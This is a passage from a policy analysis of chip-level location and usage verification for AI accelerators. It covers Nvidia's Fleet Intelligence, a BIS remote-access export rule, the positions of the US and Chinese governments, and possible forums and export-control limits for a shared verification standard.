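The industry had been more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology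 Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its announcement about neoclouds two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of checks based on signal delay at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, that distance corresponds to a very short round trip:

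`2 × 32 km / 200 km per millisecond = 0.32 milliseconds`

An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to make two neighbouring data centres indistinguishable. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other limits. Only Nvidia's two newest generations support the signed reports, well-resourced adversaries might be able to fake a location, and the checks cannot show who is using a chip. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer who refuses.

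These checks would inconvenience smugglers moving thousands of chips to another country, but a government that suspected a rival state of cheating would need stronger evidence. Fleet Intelligence also weakens Nvidia's answer to the Chinese regulator. The software is still separate from the chip and has no announced off-switch, but a neocloud that must run it to buy Nvidia's products hardly controls it.

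### The remote-access rule

Even perfect location checks would not detect a Chinese company renting accelerators in Malaysia. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to close that gap, and the rule took effect four days later. The agency said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, while still promoting American technology abroad.

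Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold equals:

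`12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s`

That is far smaller than the clusters that train leading models. Companies cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

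The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except when the customer has an American parent company. Governments in these countries might support a shared specification if it let them satisfy both the United States and China with one set of reports.

To enforce the rule, officials need to know who the customer is and how much computing it receives. A chip cannot show who owns a customer, so the operator has to check company records. The operator also has to link each customer to the chips it used, and signed usage records would help only with that step. With each new restriction of this kind, the United States demands more information that Chinese companies have good reason to withhold.

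### What the two governments have said

China does not appear to have published a general position on verification inside chips. Its complaint about the H20 was that a foreign company or government might secretly control a chip in China. A government with that concern could reject all verification features, or it could accept open ones that applied equally to American data centres.

China's own accelerator standards do not establish whether it would accept a shared one. The 2025 specification from the Cyber Security Association of China does not cover location or usage, which suggests that Chinese drafters see chip security mainly as protection for the chip's owner.

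China has been clearer about international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, and an American export mandate is close to that. In July 2025 China published an action plan that supported work through ISO and IEC, so a standard adopted through those bodies would fit the plan. That month it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

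The American government has been wary of international institutions but open to verification. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The AI Action Plan also called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including those that write standards. But the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

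The two countries have reached limited agreements on related subjects. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement required no inspections. Under a trade deal in late 2025, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies owned by firms already under them, and China in return suspended new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The US suspension was due to last only until 9 November 2026. The deal shows that each government will ease restrictions if the other does the same, so access to chips could be part of a future bargain over verification.

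### Whether mandates help or hurt

American mandates could make a shared specification easier to write. They would bring investment in location servers and signed reports, and the studies BIS must send to Congress would show which mechanisms work. China might respond with its own mandate. A cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil that bought from both Nvidia and Huawei would then have to maintain two reporting systems and would have good reason to ask for a single one. TPM 2.0 benefited from a similar incentive, since manufacturers wanted one design they could sell everywhere.

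That incentive depends on companies selling in both markets, and the accelerator market is splitting. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that accompany the Chip Security Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. China is excluding foreign chips from state-funded data centres. If no accelerator is sold in both countries, fewer manufacturers will save money by supporting both countries' requirements.

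A common specification would still be useful if the market split. China's second-generation TCM followed the TPM 2.0 command set even though Chinese companies made the chips and used Chinese algorithms. A split could also make verification more valuable, because each government would learn less about the other's computing through ordinary trade. American inspectors may be able to ask where an exported H200 is, but have no comparable way to ask about a Huawei chip.

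This answers the commercial objection but not the political one. The H20 dispute has linked location verification in China with American sanctions, and the mandates keep strengthening that link. A Chinese official who proposed accepting it would have to explain why a function the regulator had called a danger was now safe. Anti-smuggling officials also have reason to keep some of their methods secret, but rival states would accept only a specification their own experts could study in full.

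Other countries eventually accepted WAPI's once-secret cipher in TPM 2.0, so attitudes can change. But nine years passed between the ruling against foreign TPMs and China's vote for the international standard, and a government that wanted to limit dangerous AI development could not wait that long.

Early technical choices may matter as much as attitudes. The Trusted Computing Group had to redesign TPM 1.2 to allow a second hash function, and adding a Chinese verifier later could be just as disruptive if the Commerce Department approves systems that send reports only to an American manufacturer and BIS. Published message formats, registered algorithm numbers and room for several verifiers would take little extra work if designers included them from the start. CBO's summary of the bill mentions no role for another government, so whether systems included these features would probably depend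 on how the Commerce Department wrote the regulations.

The mandates probably make the technology more likely to be developed but reduce the chance of an agreement. Engineers can revise a message format more easily than governments can overcome a belief that the feature is a weapon. The United States could improve the odds by showing that the features can serve someone other than American export officials. It could do this by applying the same checks to accelerators at home, or by giving host governments a copy of every report about chips on their territory.

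### Where the two could write it

JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC, adopted TPM 2.0, but a shared accelerator standard could also come from an industry consortium or a treaty. A consortium would have more engineers who build accelerators, and a treaty could create obligations that neither JTC 1 nor a consortium can.

| Forum | Who decides | Can either state veto a text? | What it could settle |
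|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies, by vote | No | Stable, published formats and test methods |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | No, though governments can restrict their own companies | Detailed specifications and sample code |
| Treaty body | Governments | Usually yes, if there are only two parties | What to verify, who may check it and what happens after a violation |

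One advantage of JTC 1 is that both countries already take part in it and have approved a security chip standard there. But its standards are voluntary, and most of its voting countries would not be party to a bilateral AI agreement. It would also be a poor place to negotiate how much computing a data centre may use, because its members are standards bodies with no authority over national security.

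A consortium could start sooner. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, in 2022. Chinese engineers can study its published code, which is an advantage over a proprietary design, but they might not want to depend on a project that American companies founded. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared American trade restrictions. A consortium for accelerators might also need a legal home outside the United States.

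Arms control offers a model for the political decisions. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia used a bilateral commission to settle practical questions about inspections and exchanges of missile test data. Both had to agree to any new procedure. A similar commission for AI could decide which reports the United States and China owed each other and leave engineers to define the message formats.

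Dividing the task would probably work best. The two governments would agree on what to verify, a consortium would write and test the specification, and JTC 1 could publish it once it was stable. TPM 2.0 is a precedent only for the last two steps. Companies could prepare useful formats before the governments agreed, but they could not commit either government to accepting a report.

### What export controls allow

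American export controls make it harder to work jointly on standards but do not forbid it. After the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, American companies were unsure what they could discuss with Huawei's engineers in standards meetings. The engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days.

The Commerce Department created an exception to its export controls for standards work with Huawei in June 2020, extended it to other companies on the Entity List in 2022 and revised it in 2024. Published information is generally exempt from the controls. American and Chinese engineers could therefore write an open specification together, even though Huawei and Cambricon, which helped draft China's accelerator standard, are on that list.

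Testing real products would be much harder. The exception mainly covers less sensitive technology, so an American company would probably still need a licence to show Chinese evaluators the unpublished design of a leading accelerator. The AI Overwatch Act could make it illegal for at least 18 months to send them a Blackwell chip to take apart. Chinese companies would also have reasons to keep Huawei's designs from American laboratories.

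The two countries could start with equipment that reveals less, such as network taps or a small security processor with a published design. The United States already requires an outside laboratory to check every shipment to China, and the two governments could build on this by choosing a laboratory they both accept and letting each send observers. To evaluate leading accelerators, American evaluators would need China's permission and Chinese evaluators would need an exemption from American law. Neither government has much reason to grant these until both have decided they want an agreement.
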